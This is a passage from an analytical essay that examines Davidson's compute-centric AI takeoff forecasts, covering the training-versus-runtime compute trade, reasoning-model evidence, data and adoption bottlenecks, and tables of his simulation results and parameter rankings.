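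That example assumes a one-for-one exchange, which is the favourable end of the range in Ord's essay. Each tenfold cut in training compute reduces the amount of work the developer can get done in two ways, because the hardware is ten times smaller and the weaker AI needs more runtime compute to do the same work. The table shows how many AGIs' worth of work the hardware could do at different exchange rates.

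| Largest training run | 10 times the thinking per tenfold cut in training | 30 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e36 FLOP (no trade) | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 1e35 | 100 billion | 33 billion | 10 billion |
| 1e34 | 1 billion | 110 million | 10 million |
| 1e33 | 10 million | 370,000 | 10,000 |

A training run 14 to 53 times too small is still enough to replace 3.5 billion workers, depending on the exchange rate between training and runtime compute. A run about 1,000 times too small is enough to replace the world's AI researchers, except perhaps at the worst rate. The real limits are somewhat looser, because the largest run in Davidson's projections uses only about a tenth of the world's AI compute. He estimates that the trade could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and possibly more.

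The surplus is much smaller if AGI is easy to train. If training it takes 1e30 FLOP, developers could still use some of their compute to speed up AI research with a weaker model, but they would have none to spare for automating the whole economy. The trade therefore changes forecasts least for people who already expect AGI soon.

### What the trade does to the forecast

Trading training compute for runtime compute brings full automation forward by about five years. It also means that full automation could come before AGI, which Davidson defines as AI that can do every task *without* the trade. Otherwise the two would arrive together, but with the trade, a weaker AI given enough runtime compute could automate all cognitive work first.

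The trade affects the length of takeoff less than its dates. Without the trade, takeoff in the best-guess run lasts about five years, from around 2039 to 2044. The critic who read the simulator's source code gives 2036 for 20% automation and 2040 for full automation, about three and a half years apart. These dates seem to come from the playground with the trade switched on. If so, the trade makes takeoff start about three years earlier and shortens it by about a year and a half.

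A likely reason for the shorter takeoff is that the surplus grows with the size of the training run. At 1e32 FLOP, the 20% mark, the hardware could run only about a billion AGI-sized copies. Weaker AIs probably need less compute each, but the surplus is still much smaller at the start of takeoff than at the end.

The playground probably began including the trade by default in the second half of 2023. In the June text, the trade is an addition to the best-guess run, but by December the default date was 2040.

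The random runs seem to have included the trade by June, when Davidson listed it among the reasons their median date was earlier than the one in Bio Anchors. If so, the three-year median already includes some benefit from the trade, while the five-year best-guess run does not. Davidson attributes the two-year difference to a narrower gap and to research being easier to automate, but the trade may explain part of it.

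### Where the trade stops

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* rates the model's omission of this trade as a high-severity fault, because the results are so sensitive to it and developers would almost certainly use it. Davidson had written that experiments supported the trade for a few orders of magnitude, while theory seemed to support continuing it more or less indefinitely. The reviewer disagreed that theory and experiment conflicted, and sent him a theoretical model in which the trade stops at about three orders of magnitude.

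Running a model many times can make up for less training, but there might be a limit because someone still has to recognise the right answer. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and also 1% of the wrong ones. About half of the answers it accepts will be correct. If a weaker model solves the problem only once in 10,000 attempts, just 1% of the accepted answers will be correct, and making more attempts won't improve that proportion. The trade can go much further where checking is almost perfect, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify.

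The simulator models this limit with a separate input that caps how far longer thinking can reduce the training requirement for full automation. If the cap is three orders of magnitude and the requirement is 1e36 FLOP, no model trained with less than 1e33 FLOP could automate everything, however long it thought. Davidson ranks the cap seventh among the inputs that matter most for takeoff speed, behind inputs such as the gap, the parallelisation penalty and the bottleneck from tasks that AI can't yet do.

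Research at Epoch supported a cap of about this size. A month after Davidson's June text, Villalobos (2023) examined several techniques in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* and found that combining them could extend the trade to two or three orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes a rule of thumb from the same research that each technique saves about one order of magnitude by itself. In a later analysis of why AI might have increasing returns, Epoch AI also wrote that the useful range is often a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns beyond it in either direction.

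### What reasoning models have shown

OpenAI released the first reasoning model in late 2024. Reasoning models use long chains of thought to break problems down and detect their own mistakes. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) uses results from many models to investigate whether limits on training compute could still restrain AI if developers can make up for them at runtime. On some science and maths benchmarks, a model without reasoning would need ten times as much training to match a reasoning model of similar size.

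That tenfold gain came partly from training the models to reason well, not only from trading training compute for runtime compute. Forethought reproduces OpenAI's results for its first reasoning model, o1, which show how the model's scores on a maths competition depend on both this extra training and thinking time.

Ruiloba Portilla also estimates the exchange rate directly. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 1e25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla calls this 1.4 orders of magnitude more runtime compute, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

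Larger models also use more compute per token. The Chinchilla scaling laws, a standard rule for dividing training compute between model size and data, imply that a model with ten times the training compute should be about three times as large, and so use about three times as much compute per token. If the models in this comparison followed the rule, the smaller ones made up for having a tenth of the training compute by using only four or five times as much runtime compute, which is better than the one-for-one exchange in Davidson's example.

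This probably makes the trade look too good. The two groups contain different models, and some of the smaller ones may have been newer, with better algorithms or training data. A cleaner comparison uses two models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one was trained with nine times as much compute and scored higher at every amount of thinking that Ruiloba Portilla compared.

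The smaller model's gain from thinking longer depended on the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each additional token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which tests AI agents in customer service, the smaller model gained more per token. The larger model tended to have the advantage on harder benchmarks, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence for a general rule.

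If this pattern holds, it is a problem for how the simulator uses the trade. The last tasks AI learns are by definition the hardest for it. If thinking longer helps a small model much more with easy tasks than with hard ones, the trade should lower the training requirement for 20% of tasks by more than the requirement for 100%. Takeoff would then start earlier but last *longer*, whereas in the playground the trade appears to make it shorter. The surplus of runtime compute tends to shorten takeoff, and we don't know which effect is stronger.

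Ruiloba Portilla finds diminishing returns among the models released in each half-year. Scores stop rising past some number of tokens, and in most periods the run that used the most tokens did not get the highest score. But newer models can usually benefit from more tokens than older ones could, so this limit has been rising.

The reviewer was therefore right that developers would trade training compute for runtime compute and that this trade has a limit. A saving of one order of magnitude in training compute now looks well supported, but a saving of three looks less so, especially for the hardest tasks. Ruiloba Portilla discusses Ord's worry that longer thinking could make a model trained with 1e24 FLOP perform like one trained with 1e27, a saving of three orders of magnitude, and concludes that the plateaus are some evidence against that possibility.

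### Who would pay for it?

The critic who read the source code accepts that there may be a good theoretical case for the trade but doubts that it applies to AI doing ordinary jobs. If companies already find it expensive to fit AI into their work, they may only want models that are cheap to run. The critic therefore disabled the trade in one experiment, which also included two other changes.

The critic's objection about runtime cost had merit at 2022 prices. *Takeoff speeds report* mostly ignores the cost of running AI, reasoning that anyone could rent a human brain's worth of compute for about $10 an hour. That price assumes a brain needs 1e15 FLOP per second. Davidson's best guess for AGI is ten times higher, which raises the price to $100 an hour. An AI that thinks 100 times as long to make up for less training would cost $10,000 an hour. Davidson acknowledges in a footnote that the first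 AI able to do a task might be very expensive to run, in which case the date when automation becomes profitable matters more.

By the time anyone can afford a run of 1e34 FLOP, though, compute must be far cheaper. Suppose that run costs $100 billion and that compute costs the same for training and running. An hour of AGI-level work, with the hundredfold extra thinking, takes

3,600 seconds × 1e16 × 100 = 3.6e21 FLOP,

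which is about one part in three trillion of the training run and costs about 4 cents. Almost any business could pay that. If AGI required only 1e30 FLOP and the $100 billion run were 1e28, the same hour would cost $36,000. The critic's objection is therefore weak at Davidson's best guesses and strong if AGI takes much less compute to train.

Industry practice since 2023 gives the critic some support. Developers often make the opposite trade, using extra training to save runtime compute. They train a small model on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a small model costs less to run for millions of users. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the size of models relative to the recommended size has roughly halved every 15 months. But developers also sell reasoning models that use a great deal of runtime compute, so the demand for cheap AI has not prevented the trade Davidson described.

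Falling prices also make the extra cost of longer thinking temporary. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of AI benchmarks falls by a factor of about 73 a year. At that rate, something 100 times too expensive becomes affordable in 13 months. The estimate is very uncertain, and other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000. Epoch estimates that prices fall by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. Even at a factor of nine, the wait would be about two years.

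The surplus has not appeared yet. Epoch AI estimated in its May 2026 newsletter *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Epoch AI's research page *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. More efficient use of hardware presumably accounts for much of the difference.

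Davidson's calculation gives ten trillion copies only after a training run of 1e36 effective FLOP. For a run of 1e27, the same formula gives 10,000, so the scarcity of runtime compute in 2026 is consistent with his calculation. Because of that scarcity, companies have to choose between letting models think longer on each task and serving more customers, a choice that the ten-trillion figure makes look unnecessary.

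Developers can also use runtime compute to improve the next model. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that the consequences of the shift towards runtime compute depend on whether companies use it to serve customers or to train models inside the lab. A model could think for a long time about many problems, and a new model of similar size could then learn from its best answers. The new model would give good answers more quickly, and developers could repeat the process.

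A cap on how much one model gains from thinking longer wouldn't limit this cycle in the same way, because each round starts from a better model. We can't tell from Ruiloba Portilla's data whether companies are completing the cycle, but cheaper runtime compute makes it easier to try. The simulator's trade between training and runtime compute doesn't include the cycle, so in Davidson's framework it would have to count as better software.

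## New methods, data and delays that the simulator leaves out

The Full Takeoff Model treats every advance in AI methods as better software, whose only effect is to multiply compute. Davidson assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, if experts had two to five years to experiment with it and design the training run. Later discoveries reduce that amount, but in the model none of them is necessary for AGI.

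Playground users can speed up software research or lower the AGI training requirement, but no setting makes a discovery more useful in larger training runs, makes training data run short, or leaves a capable AI unused for three years.

### Software gains that grow with scale

If better software multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale, an algorithm that halves the compute needed to train a small model also halves it for a very large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates this with a graph of ability against training compute, where a better algorithm shifts the whole line sideways without changing its slope. The invited reviewer objects in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that a better algorithm can also change the slope.

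The reviewer's main evidence comes from speech. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, trained two kinds of network to predict roughly the next tenth of a second of a recording: LSTMs, an older design, and transformers, the design behind today's language models. Both made smaller errors with more compute, down to a floor that neither could pass. The error above that floor, called the reducible loss, followed a power law:

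LSTM: loss ∝ compute^(-0.167)

transformer: loss ∝ compute^(-0.197)

Halving the loss took 64 times as much compute with LSTMs and 34 times as much with transformers. LSTMs did better in small runs, and the reviewer puts the crossover at 3.5e18 FLOP. Beyond it, the two designs match when

LSTM compute / 3.5e18 = (transformer compute / 3.5e18)^1.18

where 1.18 is 0.197 divided by 0.167. A transformer trained with 1e24 FLOP therefore does as well as an LSTM trained with about ten times as much. At 1e36 FLOP, the advantage is about 1,400-fold. Anyone who measured it at 1e24 and treated it as constant would understate it at 1e36 by a factor of about 150. The reviewer thinks progress of this order might come every five to ten years, and three such changes before AGI would raise the error to several million.

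The factor of 150 is too high for Davidson's model, which requires 1e36 FLOP with the *old* algorithms. The better design would need a run of about 2e33 FLOP. Its advantage at that size is about 460-fold, so the understatement is closer to 50-fold.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran a similar comparison on text and found a larger difference, with exponents of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. When they removed four later improvements from a modern transformer, its exponent fell only slightly, to 0.089. Most of the improvements they tested gave a fixed gain, and together these gains came to less than tenfold.

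They estimate that, for training runs of a size typical in 2023, better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given result 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling laws, whose benefits grow with the size of the run. For a run of only 1e16 FLOP, the total gain might be just 20-fold.

So the reviewer was right that the size of the multiplier depends on scale, but changes in the exponent seem to be rare. Gundlach and colleagues found one in eleven years, slightly less often than the reviewer's guess. (They assume that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, give a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other estimates, of sevenfold and twentyfold, in which the gain also grows with scale.)

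A steeper slope shrinks the gap between 20% and 100% automation, whereas a constant multiplier brings both closer by the same number of orders of magnitude. The table covers a scenario in which someone discovers a design before takeoff that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, and effective compute otherwise grows at the best-guess pace.

| Exponents measured on | Ratio of exponents | A gap of four orders of magnitude becomes | A five-year takeoff becomes |
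|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 1.18 | 3.4 | 4.2 years |
| Text | 1.39 | 2.9 | 3.6 years |

These are long extrapolations. The largest LSTM training runs on text used less than 1e17 FLOP, and Epoch AI is wary of extrapolating from them even to 1e23, let alone 1e36. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between their exponents by 25% either way, their 3,360-fold total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curve fixed at a point they had measured.

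Scale dependence also weakens the feedback loop that makes takeoff fast. In the simulator, software progress comes from research, but if much of the past gain came from using a few discoveries in ever larger training runs, research contributed less than the simulator assumes. Using figures from an earlier version of the same study, Forethought estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every seven months as runs grew, and would have doubled only every 13 months if runs had stayed at 1e18 FLOP.

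That would roughly halve r, the returns to research, for AI working with a fixed supply of chips. Davidson's value of 1.25 would fall to about 0.6, too low for software progress to sustain itself. But the supply of chips grows quickly during takeoff, and larger runs would provide much of the gain that research no longer explains. This therefore weakens the case for an explosion on fixed hardware more than it weakens the three-year forecast.

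Forethought adds that slow past progress at a fixed scale may not predict future progress. Some methods look useless in small runs, so a lab that reaches 1e32 FLOP could find improvements that nobody can detect today.

### When a new method changes what AI can do

The reviewer thinks some advances don't fit on the scale. One example is chain-of-thought prompting, which the reviewer compares to a person moving from quick intuition to deliberate thought. Measures of algorithmic efficiency track how much compute it takes to reach the same score on the same task, so they can't be used to predict a trick that makes a trained model work differently. The reviewer wouldn't be shocked if another such trick led to AGI within a few years.

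In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues later tried to measure such tricks in units of compute. They looked for published cases in which a model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it, and used the ratio of the two models' training compute as a minimum value for the enhancement. By this measure, chain of thought was worth more than nine times as much training compute on many benchmarks, but it made the model about ten times as expensive to run.

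However, the amount of compute a new method is equivalent to varies with the task and the size of the model. OpenAI's method for training models to follow instructions improved scores on tests of that skill as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would, but it gave no gain on many other language benchmarks. Chain of thought also tends to help larger models more. These results therefore don't supply the single multiplier that the simulator needs for every task at every scale.

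Even so, a change in kind need not be a large jump. A ninefold gain is just under one order of magnitude. Davidson expects human investment alone to deliver half an order of magnitude a year, so the gain equals about two years of that growth. If the gain arrived all at once in the middle of a five-year takeoff, it would shorten takeoff by a little over a year. If it arrived before takeoff and helped with every task equally, it would only make takeoff start sooner.

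The gains from reasoning models since then have been large but spread over time. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, and improved them for 18 months through additional training alone. The reviewer was right that a new way of using language models would matter a great deal, but developers still needed time and compute to make use of it.

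### Training data

The simulator has no input for data. Davidson acknowledges that this could make the simulated takeoff too short if good data is slow to gather, or too long if it is easy to gather. He also notes that the supply of high-quality data isn't already doubling every one to three years.

Kannegieter argued in December 2023 that training data would get worse as AI-written text spread across the web. He cited research in which models trained on other models' output lost the rarer parts of the original data. He also expected copyright lawsuits, unions and newspapers to make some of the best human writing unavailable for training. He thought these problems could delay automation by years.

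Since then, data seems to have become one of the main sources of progress. Epoch AI describes a shift from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, designed to teach the skills developers want. One technique is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation alone can't advance the most capable models, because it needs a stronger model to copy.

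Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements to models since GPT-2 with improvements to the data. GPT-2 learned mostly from about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, open datasets drew on the whole internet, with trained classifiers choosing the text most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han found that most pretraining progress came from better data, though they call it naive to conclude that all the work on models mattered much less.

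These results weaken Kannegieter's prediction, but they also reveal an assumption in Davidson's. Estimates of software progress usually include gains from better data, so projecting that progress forward assumes that data will keep improving. Much of the recent improvement in data came from finding and copying human expertise, which will stop providing gains once AI is better than the best people.

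Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines this problem. Above human level, AI would have to create better examples than any it had seen, by thinking for a long time or by designing harder problems with checkable answers. It would also lose some of its advantage whenever it invented a new technique, because it would have little material to learn from. Today's models understand the transformer from millions of human explanations and pieces of code, which wouldn't exist for the transformer's successor.

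Both problems slow progress, but Forethought argues that they slow every stage by about the same proportion. If three stages of 12, 9 and 7 months each took 50% longer, they would take 18, 13.5 and 10.5 months, so progress would still accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion. This estimate depends on the proportional slowdown staying the same from stage to stage, which nobody can yet check.

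The need for more training data could cause longer delays before AI research is fully automated. Forethought thinks this is plausible if skills learned through reinforcement learning keep transferring poorly to new tasks, because developers might then have to build training data for most parts of a researcher's job. These delays would fall within takeoff as Davidson defines it, so leaving them out probably makes the takeoff he forecasts too short.

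The need for data could also lengthen the final part of takeoff. Takeoff ends only when AI can readily do every cognitive task, and an AI that is brilliant at research might still lack examples of how a particular hospital or accounting department works. Forethought calculates that if a thousand people in each job recorded their work for four months, they would provide about 300 years of experience per job. Companies might refuse to share what makes them competitive, but Forethought guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. Davidson's definition of "readily" already allows a year for adjustments, which might cover some of this delay.

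All of this gets easier if AI learns from fewer examples. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that Davidson expects this to happen quickly, partly because human learning shows that it is possible.

### Abstract reasoning

Kannegieter's other technical objection was that the AI of 2023 could not apply what it had learned to unfamiliar situations, however much compute it had. His best evidence was ARC, a set of visual puzzles that require the solver to infer a rule from a few examples. The best program had scored 31%, while people averaged 84%. He also cited a test in which language models could predict what ordinary Python code would do but struggled when the researchers made lists start at 1 instead of 0. He expected researchers to solve the problem, probably soon, but thought progress might stop until they did.

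Chollet and colleagues (2025) introduced a harder set of puzzles in *ARC-AGI-2* and reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3. Scores on those puzzles have since risen steeply.

Kannegieter's narrower claim, that the methods of 2020 would have needed more than extra compute, is still open. Nobody has trained a 2020-style model with anything like 1e36 FLOP, and developers made much of the recent progress with newer methods.

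How a missing breakthrough affects takeoff depends on which tasks require it. If AI can't do the first 20% of tasks without it, takeoff would start later but wouldn't necessarily last longer. If only the last few tasks require it, takeoff could last as long as the search for the breakthrough takes.

### Delays in using AI

Kannegieter also expected companies to keep people in charge wherever one mistake could be fatal. He pointed out that Cruise, then a leading maker of driverless cars, still needed human intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles. Even after AI becomes reliable, regulators and customers may take years to trust it. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) warns that people make badly wrong predictions by confusing how fast a technology develops with how fast it spreads.

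Davidson's forecast is about what AI could readily do, so slow adoption doesn't directly contradict it. But AI speeds up research only when researchers use it. If they adopt early systems late, AGI arrives later and takeoff lasts longer. Davidson expects short delays in AI research and chip production, where there are no wary customers and fewer regulations. He also thinks better AI may be easier to adopt, which would shorten takeoff. For example, if people take five years to adopt weak systems but only one to adopt strong ones, the effects of both arrive close together.

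He allows for some of this by choosing a smaller effective FLOP gap. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objects that a smaller gap and a delay can have the same effect on the length of takeoff but produce very different growth along the way. With a smaller gap, AI that can do 20% of tasks needs more training and arrives later. With a delay, the AI already exists, and a lab could use it privately while the rest of the economy catches up.

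The difference is greatest when software improves itself. Suppose software takes 12 months to double and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. The formula then gives an infinite number of doublings within five years. If every improvement also takes a month to put into use, the twentieth doubling takes five weeks instead of five days. No doubling can take less than a month, so growth becomes very fast but never explosive. Changing the gap can't reproduce this, because it changes how far AI has to improve without limiting how fast it can improve.

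A short delay matters less for takeoff itself. Four orders of magnitude is about 13 doublings, so a one-month delay after each would add about 13 months. Training a new model could cause a longer delay. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, identify months-long training runs as one of the main obstacles to rapid progress, though they think AI developers may find ways around this obstacle.

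The simulator reallocates displaced workers instantly, which affects its results for research as well as for GDP. If programmers need a year to become good at choosing experiments, automating their coding speeds up research less during that year, and takeoff takes longer.

Delays could make AI's visible effects more sudden even as they slow its development. Davidson expects the economic impact to lag behind AI's abilities until AI is well above human level, when it might remove the obstacles itself. AI could then become able to overpower humanity many years sooner after it actually adds $10 trillion a year to the economy than the simulator implies, and it might even gain that ability first.

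### Losing Taiwan's chips

Kannegieter's last objection is that the simulator leaves out a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and he thought an invasion would destroy that capacity. He estimated that TSMC's competitors were about 20 months behind, so he added 20 months to the forecast in that case. He cited an April 2023 survey of international relations scholars that put the chance of an attack within a year at nearly 24% (none occurred), and a prediction market that gave a 40% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2035.

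Multiplying 40% by 20 months gives an expected delay of eight months. But software can keep improving and spending can keep growing while chip development is stalled, so losing 20 months of chip development does not by itself delay AI progress by 20 months. Graphics chips have historically improved by 28% a year, so 20 months of lost improvement amounts to about 0.2 orders of magnitude. AI developers would normally gain that much effective compute in about five months.

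The chip shortage would probably be much worse than the loss of technology. A competitor that matched TSMC's best chips after 20 months would still have to build enough factories to replace TSMC's output, which could take years. Existing chips would keep working, but for a while supply could not grow as fast as the simulator projects after wake-up. An invasion during takeoff would therefore lengthen it, perhaps by more than Kannegieter's 20 months, while an earlier invasion would mainly delay its start.

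### Davidson's corrections

Davidson uses his own judgment to adjust his results for some of these omissions. He lengthens takeoff by about 30% in general to allow for slow adoption in AI research, slow reallocation of workers, and the time needed to gather data and develop AI systems. He also adds about ten percentage points to the probability that takeoff lasts less than a year, mostly because a sudden jump in ability could carry AI across even a wide gap.

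He puts the chance of a substantial jump around human level, meaning more than ten years of progress at once, at about 6%. Ten years of progress at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year would cross his entire best-guess gap. Since 6% is less than the ten percentage points he adds, smaller jumps across narrower gaps presumably account for some of the difference.

The two corrections nearly cancel at the median, but the extremes change more. Lengthening the simulated takeoffs by 30% raises the median from 2.9 years to 3.8. Assigning a tenth of the probability to sudden jumps then lowers it to about 3.2 years, close to the three years in his personal estimate. The chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, interpolated from his published percentiles, rises from about 15% to about 25%. The 90th percentile rises from 12.5 years to 20, a 60% increase, so he must be allowing for more than the general 30%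 lengthening at the slow end.

He does not account for governments or companies deliberately holding AI back because they fear a catastrophe. His 30% covers ordinary testing and gradual release, so a pause of several years would be an additional delay.

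## Whether the short estimate depends on disputed parameters

Davidson's simplest calculation gives a takeoff of eight years, and his published median is about three. He reports a figure for each stage in between. The last column of the table shows the average pace, which is the gap divided by the length of takeoff.

| Stage | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Takeoff | Pace (orders a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
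| Simple division, no help from AI | 4 | 8 years | 0.5 |
| Simulator with bottlenecks on investment, still no help from AI | 4 | 12 years | 0.33 |
| AI helps with research and production | 4 | 5 years | 0.8 |
| Random inputs, which narrow the median gap | 3.3 | 4 years | 0.8 |
| Random inputs also let research be easier to automate than other work | 3.3 | 3 years | 1.1 |

Adding AI's help first and then narrowing the gap shortens the estimate from 12 years to three. AI's help accounts for eight of the nine years removed, and the narrower gap accounts for one. If the gap is narrowed first, that accounts for about two years. In either order, the three-year estimate depends mainly on how much AI speeds up its own development before it can do everything.

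Davidson gives rough numbers for the start of that process in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about conclusions he thinks hold even for people who reject his framework. His conservative estimate is that AI would do 20% of the cognitive work in AI research when takeoff begins, making research about 1.3 times as fast. His somewhat aggressive estimate is that it would do 40%, making research about 1.8 times as fast. He gives a 15% chance that the effect is smaller than the conservative estimate and a 30% chance that it is larger than the aggressive one.

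His slides for a talk, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, reach three years by a different route.

| Case | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Pace (orders a year) | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | 0.5 years |
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | 3 years |
| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | 16 years |

The conservative takeoff is 32 times as long as the aggressive one because the gap is eight times as wide and is crossed at a quarter of the speed. In the median case, better algorithms provide 0.8 of the 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, more spending provides 0.3 and cheaper compute provides 0.2. For this case, Davidson assumes that algorithms will improve and compute will get cheaper twice as fast as they did over the previous decade. If both kept their old pace, the total would be 0.8 orders of magnitude a year and the median takeoff would last 4.4 years.

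The slides and the simulator both arrive at three years, but they start from different rates of software progress. The slides use a past rate of algorithmic progress of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year and add a modest boost from AI. In the simulator, software after wake-up improves at about a third of that rate if AI gives no help, so reaching three years requires a large boost.

### The 10,000 runs

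For each input to the random runs, Davidson chose a best guess, a conservative value that slows takeoff and an aggressive value that speeds it up. Half of the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half, draws are spread evenly on a log scale, so a number between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 2 and 4.

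This rule puts the best guess in the middle of the draws, but the draws can spread much further on one side than on the other. For example, the returns to software research have a best guess of 1.25 and a range of 0.8 to 5. Before any further adjustment, a quarter of the draws are below 1, which is only slightly pessimistic, and a quarter are above 2.5, more than twice the best guess.

Davidson takes his distribution for the AGI training requirement from Bio Anchors and raises it by one order of magnitude, because AGI is a higher bar than the "transformative AI" that Bio Anchors forecasts. He also lowers the probability that training takes more compute than evolution used, from 10% to 4%.

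The inputs are correlated. If investment grows quickly in one area of AI, the simulator usually makes it grow quickly in the others. High training requirements tend to come with wide gaps and slower growth in investment. Davidson suspects that he made these correlations too strong, which would exaggerate the extreme results. But no input can fall outside the range he chose for it, which makes extreme results rarer.

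Some draws imply that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy's cognitive tasks, or more than 5% of those in AI research. The program rejects these draws and resamples every input except the AGI training requirement. Davidson does not resample that requirement because Bio Anchors had already adjusted it for the limits of existing AI, and he did not want to count the same evidence twice.

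When a draw combines a low requirement with a wide gap, the gap has to change rather than the requirement, so the median gap narrows. Someone who trusts the evidence on the gap more than the brain comparisons behind the requirement could instead keep the wide gap and conclude that AGI is harder to train. Davidson includes this argument in his strongest case for a slow takeoff. With a median gap of four orders of magnitude crossed at the same pace, takeoff would last about 3.5 years instead of 2.9, and AGI would arrive later.

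These are the full results. Each column has its own ranking, so the median takeoff and the median date may come from different runs.

| Percentile | Takeoff, whole economy (years) | Takeoff, AI research tasks only (years) | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2025.7 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2029.6 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2032.7 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 2043.3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 2070.3 |
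| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 2100 or later |
| 99% | 28 | 30.7 | 2100 or later |

Davidson knew that many people would find his training requirements too high, so he repeated the exercise with a median of about 1e31 FLOP.

| Percentile | Takeoff, whole economy (years) | Takeoff, AI research tasks only (years) | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2024.8 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2027 |
| 20% | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2028.6 |
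| 50% | 1.7 | 3.7 | 2033.7 |
| 80% | 3.9 | 6.4 | 2044.1 |
| 90% | 6.1 | 9.1 | 2054.9 |
| 99% | 20 | 24.2 | 2100 or later |

AGI's training requirement affects when AI arrives far more than how long takeoff lasts. Making AGI 100,000 times easier to train brings full automation forward by almost ten years but shortens the median takeoff by only 1.2 years. For research tasks alone, takeoff shortens by about seven months.

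Other forecasters' estimates fall between Davidson's two distributions. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* estimates that training transformative AI would take about 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude, though a commenter argues for less. Converting the 1e32 estimate to 2020 algorithms and adding Davidson's extra order of magnitude for AGI gives between 1e33 and 1e34 FLOP. For that range, the two sets of runs suggest a median takeoff of between 1.7 and 2.9 years.

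The 20% starting point is arbitrary, so Davidson also counts backwards from full automation. These are the median doubling times in the main set of runs, in years.

| Time before full automation | FLOP per dollar | Software | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 years | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Most of the acceleration happens in the last two years, when people do only a small share of the tasks. That is also when different values of rho give the most different results, so the bottom rows are much less secure than the length of takeoff. (Davidson thinks the figures for world output are too fast anyway, because the model assumes that companies put AI to use immediately.)

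### Ranking the inputs

Davidson and Epoch tested which inputs matter most for takeoff speed by moving each one from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The table gives Davidson's ranking and the main alternatives to his choices.

| Rank | Input | Alternative | Effect on takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AGI training requirement | Kokotajlo: 3e29 FLOP instead of 1e36 | Shorter |
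| 2 | Effective FLOP gap | Invited reviewer: probably wider than four orders of magnitude | Longer |
| 3 | Parallelisation penalty (lambda) | Kannegieter: 0.1 instead of 0.7 | Longer |
| 4 | Software research returns (r) | ImageNet estimate before Davidson halved it: 2.5 instead of 1.25 | Shorter |
| 5 | How much easier research is to automate than other work | Invited reviewer: possibly much easier | Shorter |
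| 6 | Bottleneck from research tasks that AI can't do (rho) | Source-code critic: -1.25 instead of -0.5 | Longer |
| 7 | Cap on how far longer thinking can replace training | Reasoning models: good evidence for one order of magnitude, less for three | Longer |

People have contested every input on the list, but some of their alternatives would lengthen takeoff and others would shorten it. Someone who adopted only the ones that lengthen it would be choosing inputs for the result they produce.

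The ranking also depends on the ranges Davidson chose. An input with a wide range will seem important even if each small change to it has little effect. The AGI requirement has a very wide range. Epoch AI ran the analysis and calls it superficial.

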